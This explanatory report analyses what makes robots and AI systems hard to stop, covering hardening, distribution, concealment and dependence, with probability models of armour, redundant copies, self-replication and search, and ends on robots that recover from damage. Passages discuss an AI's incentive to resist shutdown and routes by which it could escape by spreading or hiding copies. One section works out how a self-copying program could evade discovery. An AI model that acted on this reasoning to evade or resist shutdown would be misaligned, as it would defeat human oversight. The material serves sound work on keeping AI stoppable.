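# Can a machine be made impossible to stop? Hardening, distribution, concealment and dependence in robots and software AI

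## Four ways a machine can resist being stopped

Most machines can be stopped easily by pressing a switch, pulling out a cable or waiting for the battery to run down. But a tank can keep driving after a hit, and a submarine can escape a hunt because nobody knows where it is. A computer worm (a program that copies itself across a network) can keep spreading after its author has lost interest, and a large bank can stay open because closing it would hurt too many people. As robots and artificial intelligence (AI) take over more work, officials and researchers have begun to ask whether they could become equally hard to stop. *Can’t we just unplug it?*, by Oliver Sourbut, recounts a visit to the British foreign ministry where officials put the question in almost those words.

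The tank, the worm, the submarine and the bank stand for four kinds of resistance:

- Hardening means making a body or building withstand attack, so that a hit does not disable it.
- Distribution means existing as several copies or parts in different places, so that losing some does not end the whole.
- Concealment means escaping discovery, or passing for something that nobody needs to stop.
- Dependence is people's reliance on a system, which makes stopping it costly to them.

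Hardening and distribution can look alike because both may involve spares. The US defence acquisition guidance *Survivability and Susceptibility* lists armour and redundant critical components together as ways to limit the damage from a hit. That grouping makes sense when the spares are in the same body. A six-legged robot that can walk on five legs is hardened, because one large enough explosion would destroy all six legs, while two robots in different cities are distributed.

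### What counts as stopped

Imagine a robot that patrols a warehouse at night, and an AI model that answers a company's customers. The trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. A running copy is one instance of the model operating on particular hardware. "Stopping" either machine can mean four things.

| Level | The patrol robot | The customer-service model | What can still happen |
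|---|---|---|---|
| Body destroyed | A forklift crushes the robot | Fire destroys a server that runs the model | The owner loads the same program into a new robot; the company restarts the model on another server |
| Running copy ended | A guard shuts down the control program | The company shuts down every instance | The program starts again at the next power-up; the weights are still in storage |
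| Every stored copy erased | Owner and manufacturer delete the program | The company deletes the weights, as does everyone else who holds them | The owner buys another make of robot; the company rents a different model |
| Function ended for good | No machine patrols the warehouse again | No AI answers the customers again | Nothing |

People who disagree about whether someone could "just switch off" an AI are often talking about different rows. Ending a running copy may take seconds, but erasing every stored copy may be hopeless if thousands of strangers have downloaded the file. Which row matters depends on the harm. Destroying the body is enough to stop a robot that is about to run somebody over, but a model that could help build a weapon remains dangerous as long as anyone can start it again.

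The rows are also not strictly ordered. In *Dodging the Silver Bullet*, an article on how aircraft survive attack, Robert Richardson counts a weapon as neutralised if it has no effect, goes unused or fails in its mission. By that standard, a robot with a flat battery and no charger has stopped, even if its body is intact and its software works.

### The five steps of stopping something

Richardson, a US Air Force Reserve major who flew large, slow transport aircraft, considered the problem from the target's side. An attacker has to find the aircraft, decide to attack, reach it, hit it and do enough damage to stop it. If any of these steps fails, the aircraft delivers its load. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides the attacker's work into six steps: find, fix (confirm what the target is and exactly where), track, target (choose the means and get approval),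 engage and assess.

For machines that may be partly or wholly software, a slightly different list works better: decide to act, find the machine, reach it, disable it, and keep it from returning. Deciding comes first because everyone may already know who runs a popular service and where, leaving only the difficulty of agreeing to switch it off. Keeping the machine from returning is a separate step because software, unlike a crashed aircraft, can come back. The nearest equivalent in the military lists is the check after an attack. Richardson mentions submarine crews in the Second World War who pumped out oil and debris so that the destroyer above would think it had sunk them. Duane Wilson's *Cyber Survivability* comes closer. It lists four properties that survivability engineers work on: detectability, susceptibility to a hit, vulnerability to its effects, and recoverability, which covers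 damage control and the longer-term effects of a hit.

Each kind of resistance has its main effect at a particular step.

Dependence obstructs the decision to stop a machine. Richardson's attacker has to consider, among other things, whether the collateral damage would be too great. According to Sourbut, such damage protects a system because it makes unplugging less attractive in itself and gives the people who would suffer it an incentive to oppose the attempt. That raises the awkward question of who "we" are when we talk about unplugging the system. Stopping a machine is worthwhile only if leaving it on would do more harm than losing it, and those harms may fall on different people.

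Concealment makes a machine harder to find. Camouflage, stealth and sensor jamming all do this. So does looking harmless, because finding a target includes recognising it. Air Force doctrine likewise has a "fix" step, which must establish that a detected object is worth engaging. If sensors lose track of a moving target, the attacker may have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

Distribution makes a machine harder to reach, because it is in many places, and makes the last step harder too, because one surviving copy may be enough to restore the others. For anyone who wants to unplug a system with multiple points of failure, Sourbut distinguishes the work of locating and tracking each point from the added work of dealing with each one. Distribution therefore also makes the copies harder to find, even when none of them is hidden.

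Hardening protects a machine against attempts to disable it. Richardson's examples include the Confederate ship *Merrimac*, whose ironclad sides withstood Union broadsides, and the B-17 bombers that completed raids on Germany despite battle damage. A current example is shielding against microwave weapons, which attack a drone's electronics with pulses of energy. *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025) models the chance that one pulse is effective. The chance is high if the electronics fail at between 0.001 and 0.01 joules, values that represent lightly shielded commercial drones. It is close to zero if they fail only at 0.1 joules or more. The paper's formula and simulation agree closely, but this shows only that the model is internally consistent, and tests on real drones could give different results.

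### Why the weakest step matters most

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose a government wants to stop a model that criminals have spread to many computers. Each figure is the chance that a step works, given that all the steps before it have worked:

- decide to act: 0.9
- find the copies: 0.9
- reach them: 0.9
- disable them: 0.9
- keep the model from returning: 0.1

The government's chance of complete success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.066. Perfecting the first four steps would raise that chance only to 0.1, while improving only the last step, from 0.1 to 0.5, would raise it to about 0.33.

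An attempt to stop a machine can be no more likely to succeed than its least likely step. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) defines the likelihood of a chain of attack techniques against a space system in this way, as equal to that of the least likely technique, since all of them must succeed. A machine is therefore nearly impossible to stop if even one of the steps needed to stop it is nearly impossible. Sourbut similarly says that enough of any one property in his list can make a system very hard to unplug.

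Small errors in the inputs to this calculation compound. If the true value of each 0.9 were 0.8, the result would fall by more than a third. The result can also differ widely from other estimates of the same quantity. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), multiplying the probabilities for each phase of one type of AI-assisted cyberattack gave a success rate of 0.084, while another method gave 0.60, about seven times as much. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy. Multiplying guessed probabilities can help identify which step matters, but it is a poor way to predict an outcome.

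The calculation also covers only one attempt, and people can usually try again. Ten independent attempts, each with a 0.066 chance of success, would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because whatever defeated the first will often defeat the second, but repeated attempts are still more likely to stop a machine than a single one.

### A robot, a large model and a small model

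How hard each step is depends a great deal on what the machine needs to keep going. Three cases cover most of the ground.

A robot soon runs out of energy unless it can recharge or refuel. Once its battery or fuel tank is empty, it stops without further action from its pursuers. Over months it also needs new parts, because joints, motors and battery cells wear out, and someone has to make and install the replacements. Its computer needs chips and memory, but the robot can work without a network connection if its control program runs on board. Someone also has to pay for the electricity and repairs. The program can be copied in minutes, but building another body requires a factory.

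A large model, in the sense used here, runs only on data-centre hardware, mostly because of the memory it needs. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Holding it takes between five and thirteen data-centre chips with 80 to 200 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory needed for the computation. The chips need a steady supply of electricity, cooling, fast links to one another, a network connection to the users, and replacements when they fail. All this costs money, so a running copy usually has an owner and an address, and someone is billed for its electricity.

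An AI that runs in a data centre is comparatively easy to find, provided that someone keeps track of the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats chip location as the starting point for many plans to restrict AI, because authorities have to know where the hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. One proposed method is to have manufacturers and distributors track their shipments. Deciding to shut an AI down may be harder than finding it. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that turning off a phone does nothing to a model that runs in a corporate data centre, and that companies are reluctant to shut down a source of revenue. The site belongs to a campaigning book on the dangers of superhuman AI and gives no figures for that reluctance, but the financial incentive is clear.

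A one-terabyte copy of a large model fits on a pocket-sized drive, which uses no electricity in storage. The model is therefore very durable when it isn't running, but reviving it takes a data centre's worth of chips as well as the drive.

A small model can run on one ordinary computer or a few cheap devices. The weights of a model with eight billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, take up four gigabytes, which many laptops can hold in memory. The model needs little besides the laptop and its power supply. It can run without a network, although it needs one to spread or to act on anything far away. Running it costs almost nothing, so cutting off money does little to stop it. Many small models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights, so nobody has a complete list of the copies. However, a small model can generally do less than a large one, including less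 to keep itself running.

Some robots combine these cases, with a large model in a distant data centre steering the body over a network. Such a robot needs everything both machines need, plus the connection between them, so people can intervene in more places. If they cut the link, the body halts or falls back on whatever simple program it carries. But destroying the body leaves the model untouched and able to steer another body. A remotely steered robot is therefore easier to halt than one that carries its whole program on board, but its function may be harder to end.

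### Sourbut's six properties

Sourbut's own list divides the subject differently, into six properties that make a system hard to unplug.

- Rapidity: the system gains power so fast that nobody reacts in time, even if they have the access they need. A flash flood is one of his examples.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice either the growing power or the harmful ends it serves.
- Robustness: the act of unplugging is itself difficult, chiefly because there is no single point of failure.
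- Dependence: some or all of us benefit from the system's continued operation, whatever harm it does.
- Defence: the system may act against people who try to unplug it, with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection, or may deter them from trying.
- Expansionism: the system replicates, spreads or grows.

Three of these match the terms used here fairly easily. Imperceptibility is concealment, dependence keeps its name, and robustness covers distribution and some of hardening. Sourbut singles out expansionism because it is a common route to the other properties. This report treats it as a way of becoming distributed, since a program that sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help (self-replication) adds another place that someone must reach to stop it. According to Sourbut, the main way to halt an expanding system is to remove or protect the resources it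 uses. For a model, those are the chips, power and money already described.

Rapidity is not one of the four kinds of resistance because it leaves people less time for every step of stopping the machine but doesn't block any particular step. A system that grew powerful overnight but runs on one known server can still be stopped by unplugging that server, if anyone is still in a position to do so.

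Active defence is left out for nearly the opposite reason, which is that it can act at any stage of an attempt to stop the machine. In Richardson's examples, the threat of retaliation influences the decision to attack, interceptors keep the attacker from reaching the target, and jamming makes the weapon miss. Defence also requires the machine, or someone on its behalf, to act against its opponents, but armour, spare copies, concealment and customers who depend on the machine protect it even if it does nothing. Because defence is left out, a model that could break into the computers of the people hunting it would be harder to stop than its score on the four kinds suggests.

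Sourbut expects dependence to cause trouble first, and thinks emotional attachment to AI systems may matter as much as economic need. He thinks imperceptibility, defence and expansionism are more likely to come later, with general-purpose AI that understands its own situation, though mistakes or malice could bring them sooner.

### Wanting to survive and being able to

Sourbut calls a machine's motives "really a separate question" from the mechanics of unplugging it. According to a well-known argument, a machine might try to stay on because it will often do better at its task if nobody shuts it down. This gives it an incentive to prevent shutdown, whatever the task is. Researchers are looking for ways to make AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, but Sourbut describes that problem as technically unsolved.

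A system can be very hard to switch off without having any wish to survive, as computer worms and power grids show. The motive may belong to somebody else. Engineers build in redundancy because customers dislike outages, and criminals hide their software to protect their income. Conversely, a model might produce plans for its own escape in test after test but lack the skill, access or hardware to carry out any of them.

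*Can we just pull the plug?* combines the question of whether an AI would want to resist being stopped with the question of whether it could. If Anyone Builds It argues that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape, and that by the time its operators noticed, it might have code running elsewhere on the internet, refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. These three escape routes depend on facts that someone can check without knowing what the AI wants, such as whether a model can copy itself to a computer it does not control, how long it could run there before anyone noticed, and whether a copy small enough for stolen computers could still do much.

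## What mathematical models say about armour, copies and hiding

Simple probability formulas show how much protection a machine gets from armour, spare copies or hiding. Dependence has no comparable formula, because it affects people's willingness to stop the machine. The inputs in the worked examples are invented unless they come from a source.

### Armour against repeated hits

Aircraft engineers multiply two of the properties mentioned earlier, susceptibility to a hit and vulnerability to its effects, to get the survivability formula:

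chance of loss = chance of a hit × chance that a hit disables

If a missile hits 40% of the time and a quarter of hits disable the aircraft, the chance of loss is 10%. Halving either probability halves the chance of loss, so a designer can weigh thicker armour against better jamming. Hardening, as the term is used here, changes only the probability that a hit disables the aircraft.

The second factor depends on what counts as a kill. In *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability*, Bryant (2021) distinguishes an "attrition kill", which destroys the aircraft, from a "mission kill", which only stops it from completing its task. A patrol robot with armoured motors could be very hard to destroy but quite easy to make useless if its camera is exposed.

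Suppose an attacker hits a machine repeatedly. If the machine survives each hit with probability s, and the hits are independent, it survives k hits with probability s^k. With s = 0.9, it has about a 12% chance of surviving 20 hits. Better armour with s = 0.99 raises that to 82%, but the chance of surviving 200 hits is only 13%. If armour makes each hit a tenth as likely to disable the machine, the attacker needs roughly ten times as many hits. As long as s is below 1 and the attacker can keep hitting, the machine eventually stops.

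Armour therefore gives a robot more time, and sometimes a little is enough. A robot that takes one hit a minute with s = 0.9 has a 59% chance of lasting five minutes, which may be all it needs to cross a street, but only a 0.2% chance of lasting an hour. The extra time is also enough if the attacker runs out of ammunition or someone can repair the robot between hits. For people who want to stop a dangerous robot, the important question is how much harm it can do in that time.

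If damage builds up, so that the tenth hit is more dangerous than the first, the formula overestimates the chance of survival. It can also underestimate that chance, because some armour either defeats a given weapon every time or does not. If there is a 50% chance that the armour is completely proof against the weapon, and a 50% chance that each hit disables the machine one time in five, the chance of surviving the first hit is still 90%. But the chance of surviving 20 hits is now 51%, because in half the cases no number of hits will disable the machine. The microwave weapons discussed earlier could behave like this against well-shielded drones, and an attacker whose weapon can't get through the shielding needs a different one.

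### Spare copies that nobody replaces

Suppose the machine exists as n copies, any one of which can do the job alone. If an attack destroys each copy with probability q, independently of the others, it destroys all of them with probability q^n. With q = 0.9 and 50 copies, the attack destroys 45 copies on average, but the chance that it destroys all 50 is only about 0.5%.

Adding copies is much more efficient than adding armour. Every 22 extra copies cut the chance of total loss about tenfold, even though each copy is as fragile as before. But this result depends heavily on the copies failing independently. Paul Baran, an engineer at the American research organisation RAND, made this point while studying how a communications network might survive a nuclear attack. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, advised planners to choose redundancy so that the disturbance affecting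 each added element is roughly independent of the rest. If they fully achieve this, a linear increase in elements can bring an exponential benefit.

Suppose they don't achieve it. A common-cause failure is one event that disables many copies at once because they share something. If an event that disables every copy happens with probability c, the chance of total loss becomes

c + (1 − c)q^n

With c = 0.3, q = 0.9 and 50 copies, this is about 30%, or roughly sixty times the figure without a common cause.

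| Copies | No common cause | c = 0.05 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 10 | 35% | 38% | 54% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 5.0% | 30.0% |

*Chance of losing every copy when an attack destroys each one with probability 0.9.*

In the right-hand column, the second batch of 50 copies barely lowers the chance of total loss, which can never fall below c, however many copies there are.

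For AI models, c could easily be large. Fifty copies in one data centre share a power supply. Even if they are spread across data centres, they may use the same make of chip, and a faulty update from the manufacturer could disable them all. Copies of one model also have identical weights and usually run on the same software, so a flaw that lets someone shut down one copy may work on the others. If one company owns every copy, it can decide to shut them all down. If a shared power failure has a 5% chance, a shared software failure 10%, and the owner giving up or obeying an order 20%, and these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 32%.

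Designers should therefore remove shared weaknesses before adding copies if they want a system to last, but keep some if they want to be able to stop it. Removing these weaknesses is difficult because, for instance, different chips need different code, and a company can't readily give its product fifty independent owners.

The formula is crude, since a real event may disable half the copies instead of all or none. Estimating c is also hard, because the events that matter most are rare.

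### Parts that have to work together

The calculations so far assume that each copy can work alone. A system can also be distributed by splitting it into parts that are all necessary, but this makes it more fragile. Suppose a large model needs ten chips at once and each chip survives an attack with probability 0.9. The model keeps running with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Ten complete copies that each survived with probability 0.9 would all be lost with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

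Baran studied an intermediate case, a network whose stations can survive individually but are useless unless they can talk to one another. He measured survival as the share of stations that escape destruction and stay connected to the largest surviving group, so smaller groups cut off from it counted as lost.

Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations. He defined redundancy level one as the fewest links that would connect every station, level two as twice as many, and so on. If an attack destroys each station with probability 0.5, about half will be lost however good the links are. Extra links can only keep the surviving stations from being cut off. Baran found that at a redundancy level of about three, a negligible number of survivors were cut off even under very heavy attack, and that higher levels added little. As attacks grew heavier,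 the network held up until it reached a sharp breaking point, then deteriorated rapidly.

He also considered an attacker who tries to split the network in two by aiming at the links along one line. With 32 links to cut and weapons that each work half the time, the attacker needs 288 weapons for a better than 90% chance of splitting the network. Even then, the largest remaining group would contain almost half the original stations.

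Much of this resilience came from choosing routes after the attack. When Baran gave each pair of stations three fixed, separate paths in advance, the network lost much more of its ability to communicate. His better results assume perfect switching, where the network finds a route whenever one exists, so they are an upper limit for a network of that shape.

In Baran's grid, no station matters much more than another, but many real networks have hubs. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, most nodes had about the same number of links. In the second, called scale-free, most nodes had very few links and a handful had a great many.

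Random failures hardly affected the scale-free network. When it lost 5% of its nodes at random, the average shortest path between the rest was unchanged, because a random failure nearly always affects a node with few links. But when the researchers removed the best-connected 5%, the average path doubled in length. The network broke into small pieces once they had removed about 18% of its nodes, starting with the best-connected. The network with more evenly spread links broke up at about 28%, whether they removed nodes at random or started with the best-connected.

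The team repeated the exercise on maps of real networks. One was a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a separately run network. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The map broke up when about 3% of the nodes were removed, starting with the best-connected. Under the same kind of removal, a sample of the World Wide Web with 325,729 pages broke up at 6.7%.

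These figures describe maps about 25 years old, and the simulated attack did not include any repair or rerouting. They also measure whether nodes can reach one another, which matters only if the nodes need to. If many copies of an AI took instructions from a few central servers, removing those servers would disconnect the copies, but any copy that could work alone would keep running.

A system whose parts are still running can also fail by giving wrong answers. The mathematician John von Neumann examined this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. His basic method was to run three copies of a machine and accept the answer that at least two give. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, independently, and the vote-counter is perfect, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

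Von Neumann's vote-counters made errors too. If each machine is wrong with probability η and the vote-counter malfunctions with probability ε, the new chance of error is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Further rounds of voting hold the error at a low level if the component error rate, ε, is below 1/6. Above that, the error drifts towards 50%, no better than a coin toss, however many rounds are added. Von Neumann's proof for networks in general needed much better components, with ε below 0.73%, and the number of parts roughly tripled with each step of the calculation. A calculation of 160 steps would have required about 2 × 10^76 parts, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

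Another of his schemes needed fewer components. It replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same message, and it worked only if components failed less than 1.07% of the time. With a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires had about a 3% chance of malfunctioning per operation, and a bundle of 10,000 had a chance of less than one in a billion. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need everything multiplied about 14,000 times to run for eight hours between errors. He called this impractical with the technology of the day.

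Like the formula for spare copies, these results require errors to be independent. Von Neumann put scrambling stages into his bundles because correlated errors can grow instead of cancelling out. He also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume the same error rate for every component at every moment. A system that relies on voting is therefore vulnerable to an attacker who corrupts a majority of the copies in the same way, which gives the attacker control of the answer without destroying any copies.

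Gács (1986), building on von Neumann's model, observed that information stored during a computation decays unless something actively maintains it. Similarly, a fixed stock of copies will eventually run out if failures and attacks continue, so a system must replace lost copies to last much longer.

### Copies that make more copies

In a birth–death model of self-copying software, each running copy produces new copies at an average rate b, and faults and defenders remove each copy at an average rate d. If b is no greater than d, the copies are certain to die out eventually. If b is greater than d, they may still die out by chance, with probability (d/b)^n when there are n copies at the start.

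The formula comes from considering what happens first. Call x the chance that a line beginning with one copy eventually dies out. The next event is a removal with probability d/(b + d), and the line is finished. Otherwise the copy duplicates, and then two separate lines must both die out, which has probability x². So

x = (d + bx²)/(b + d)

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = d/b, and the smaller one is the chance that a single starter's line dies out. With n starters, all n separate lines must die out, so the chance is the single-starter chance raised to the power n.

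If each copy makes new copies at a rate of b = 1.25 a month and is removed at a rate of d = 1 a month, a population that starts from one copy has an 80% chance of dying out, even though each copy more than replaces itself on average. In 44% of cases the first copy is removed before it has made another. A population that starts from ten copies dies out with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, and one that starts from fifty with a probability of about one in 70,000. Catching a self-replicating program early is therefore far more valuable than catching it late.

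Defenders must eliminate every copy in a fixed stock. If the copies reproduce, defenders don't need to catch them all at once, provided they can hold d above b for long enough. Extinction is then certain but may be slow. With b = 0.8 and d = 1, the average number of copies shrinks by about 18% a month, so 1,000 copies take nearly three years to fall to an average of one.

A single large sweep, by contrast, may only delay the copies' spread, as armour delays the defenders. Suppose defenders remove 990 of 1,000 copies in a day, and the rates then return to b = 1.25 and d = 1. The ten survivors have an 89% chance of lasting indefinitely, and at the average growth rate they would number 1,000 again in about a year and a half.

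The model leaves out limits on hosts (the computers on which a copy can run) and learning by defenders, both of which matter a great deal for software. A program can't keep spreading once it runs short of suitable hosts. If copying attempts fail whenever they land on an occupied host, growth levels off when the share of free hosts has fallen to d/b. With the numbers above, the copies would settle at around 20% of the suitable hosts. With limited hosts, even a successful program will die out eventually, but if there are many hosts this may take so long that it offers little reassurance. A large AI model would have far fewer suitable hosts than a small one.

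Defenders who study a few copies may find a way to detect the rest, which raises d, or close the hole through which the program spreads, which lowers b. Whoever controls the program may change it in response, so neither rate stays constant. Tests of self-copying by AI models give some indication of b, and campaigns against worms and botnets (sets of hijacked computers under common control) give some indication of d, but neither rate will apply directly to a different program.

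The birth–death formula also ignores stored weights, from which somebody could restart an extinct line with n = 1.

### Hiding from a search

The mathematics of hiding comes from the theory of optimal search, which the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group began during the Second World War to hunt submarines. Coastguards later adapted it to look for survivors at sea.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the basic formula for the chance that a search misses its target. A searcher moves at random through an area A and detects anything inside a strip of width W centred on the path, but nothing outside it. The target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. The derivation splits the path, of total length L, into n short pieces. Each piece covers WL/n of the area, so the chance that it misses the target is 1 − WL/(nA). The chance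 that every piece misses is (1 − WL/(nA))^n, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as n grows.

Since the length of the search path grows with time, the chance of staying hidden for a time t can be written as e^(−ht), where h is the rate of discovery. For a searching ship or aircraft, h is the width of the strip it searches times its speed, divided by the total area. For software, if investigators inspect a random 2% of the possible computers each day and recognise the program half the time when they see it, h is 0.01 a day. The program's chance of remaining hidden after 100 days is then e^(−1), or about 37%.

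Doubling the search area halves h, and so does making the program half as easy to recognise. The Coast Guard illustrates the recognition problem with the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar picks up both ships and icebergs. Operators tell them apart by working out each object's course and speed.

A random search is wasteful because it covers some places twice and others not at all. If the searcher has just enough effort to cover the area once, a random search finds the target 63% of the time. Evenly spaced sweeps would find it every time with a perfect sensor, and 79% of the time under the visual detection model that rescue services have long used. The Coast Guard treats the random formula as a lower limit for an organised search, though perhaps a realistic estimate given wind, navigational errors and distractions.

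The simple formula also assumes a fixed h, which can be badly wrong. According to *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961), the exponential form seems fairly realistic in many military uses but has definite drawbacks in others. One drawback appears when nobody knows whether the search can work at all. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.02 a day or zero, perhaps because the program may be in a country that refuses to let investigators in. The average rate is still 0.01, but the chance of staying hidden for 100 days rises from 37% to 57%, and it never falls below 50% however long the search lasts. Measured dwell times, the periods real intruders spend in a system before they are discovered, are a better guide than a guessed constant.

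A longer search is more likely to find a hidden machine, provided the search covers the right places. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves that, under an optimal plan for finding a motionless target, the chance of detection approaches certainty as search time grows without limit. As with armour, though, the machine may only need to stay hidden until it has finished its task.

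### Many copies are hard to hide

Each extra hidden copy gives searchers another chance to find one. If N copies are hidden independently, each with discovery rate h per day, the chance that searchers find none of them within t days is e^(−Nht). With h = 0.01, the chance that all ten of ten copies stay hidden for 100 days is about 0.005%, compared with 37% for a single copy.

Keeping a secret among people follows nearly the same mathematics. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled a conspiracy that any one member could expose, by accident or on purpose. From three exposed scandals, he derived a lowest estimate of about four leaks per million members per year. At that rate, the risk of exposure stays under 5% for five years with about 2,500 members, ten years with about 1,250, and a century with 125, so doubling the membership halves the safe time.

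The estimates are rough, because the three scandals gave leak rates that differed by a factor of 60. Grimes also acknowledges that studying only exposed conspiracies could make secrets look harder to keep than they are. A later correction to the paper's equations did not change the results for groups of constant size. Programs do not feel guilt as human conspirators can, so the analogy with computers holds only in that each additional holder of a secret is another way for it to come out.

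However, the secret can be lost while some copies remain hidden. The chance that searchers find all N copies by time t is (1 − e^(−ht))^N. For ten copies and 100 days, it is about 1%. By then, the searchers have almost certainly found at least one copy and missed at least one other.

| Copies | Chance that none is found in 100 days | Chance that all are found in 100 days | Average days to first discovery | Average days to last discovery |
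|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 14% | 40% | 50 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1% | 10 | 293 |
| 100 | almost zero | almost zero | 1 | 519 |

*Each copy has a discovery rate of 0.01 a day, and searchers find the copies independently.*

More copies make a program easier to discover, so whether they help depends on what the first discovery does to it. Ten copies are much worse than one for a program that must remain unknown, such as one that is quietly preparing something, but better for a program that only needs to keep running somewhere, even though people will probably hear of it within weeks.

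Finding the first copy may also make the others easier to find. Investigators can examine its code, see which computers it has contacted and tell other people what to look for. Suppose that finding the first of ten copies raises the discovery rate for each of the remaining nine from 0.01 to 0.1 a day. The average time to find all ten drops from 293 days to 38.

The same change can decide whether a self-replicating program survives. If each copy makes another every 80 days on average, and defenders remove copies as soon as they find them, b is 0.0125 a day and d is the discovery rate. Ten copies have an 89% chance of persisting if the discovery rate is 0.01 a day, but are certain to die out if it is 0.1. Copying may itself raise the discovery rate, since a program has to contact other computers to spread to them. If this raised the discovery rate above 0.0125 a day, the program would last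 longer by copying itself less often, provided that doing so cut the discovery rate by more than the copying rate.

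## Laboratory robots that keep working after damage

Thicker armour can lower the chance that a hit disables a robot. So can the ability to find a new way to move with its remaining legs, absorb a blow that would break a stiffer machine, or replace a failed part with a working one. Researchers have built robots that do each of these things, mostly in laboratories.

Robots often break even when nobody attacks them. At the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US contest for disaster-response robots, people had to rescue many of the robots after hardware failures. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) cites one team's estimate that its humanoid ran for hours, or at most days, between failures.

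### Re-learning to walk

Engineers usually had a robot diagnose the fault and switch to a plan they had prepared for it. That fails if the robot lacks the right sensor, or if nobody foresaw the damage. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, instead had a robot work out the shape of its own body. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and its software started without a description of how the parts fitted together. The procedure was:

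1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software generates 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the tilt.
3. It searches for the movement on which the 15 models disagree most, because the result will tell it most about which models are wrong.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software revises the models to fit the new data.
5. After 16 cycles, the software takes the most accurate model, works out in simulation how such a body could move forward, and runs that gait on the real robot.

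Bongard then cut off part of a leg. The robot repeated the cycle, inferred that the leg was shorter and found a new gait to match. According to Scientific American, the robot threw itself forward like an inchworm before the damage and hobbled afterward.

Each run took 16 physical movements and about 250,000 simulations, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods had needed hundreds or thousands of physical tests. Over 30 runs, choosing the most informative movement gave more accurate models than moving at random. But the damaged robot started with the best model from the earlier runs, and its software considered only changes in limb size, which was the kind of damage it had.

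*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that adapted to damage without diagnosing it. The robot had six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera for estimating its speed. Before the robot was damaged, a computer built a catalogue of gaits, each described by 36 numbers that controlled the joints. The catalogue sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, in steps of 25%. With five possible values for each of six legs, it had 5^6, or 15,625, slots.

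The computer first simulated 400 random gaits. It then repeatedly copied a gait from the catalogue, altered the copy at random and simulated the result. It added a gait to the catalogue if the gait's slot was empty or held a slower one. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks, the catalogue held some 13,000 gaits.

These simulated speeds describe an intact robot, so many are wrong after an injury. Gaits that barely use the damaged leg should still work, however, and the search is designed to find them quickly:

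1. For every gait x, the software holds a predicted speed μ(x), which starts as the simulated speed, and an uncertainty σ(x), which starts the same for all gaits.
2. The robot tries the gait with the highest μ(x) + κσ(x). The constant κ, set at 0.05, controls how strongly the search favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain.
3. The robot walks for a few seconds and measures how far it got.
4. The software corrects its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar gaits. It also lowers their uncertainty.
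5. The search stops once the best gait tried so far reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

After a single test of gait a, and ignoring measurement error, the correction in step 4 is

μ(x) = s(x) + k(x, a) × (m(a) − s(a))

where s is simulated speed, m is measured speed, and k is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose gait A should reach 0.30 metres per second but manages only 0.05. Gait B has a simulated speed of 0.28 and a similarity to A of 0.7, so its prediction falls to about 0.1. Gait C, which is quite unlike A, keeps its prediction of 0.25. The robot tries C next, measures 0.23 and stops, because nothing else in the catalogue now looks better. (These speeds and similarities are invented.) One bad trial can rule out a whole family of gaits, which is why the robot needs so few.

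| Damage | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

*Speed in metres per second in the tests by Cully and colleagues; the right-hand column gives medians. The undamaged robot reached 0.24 with the standard gait and 0.32 with the search.*

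For these four kinds of damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials, though the slowest runs took more than two minutes. The search reached its limit of 20 trials in two of the 240 runs, a total that includes tests on the undamaged robot, and the robot then used the best gait found. People still had to build the simulator, choose how to sort the gaits, and decide how large a drop in speed should start the search.

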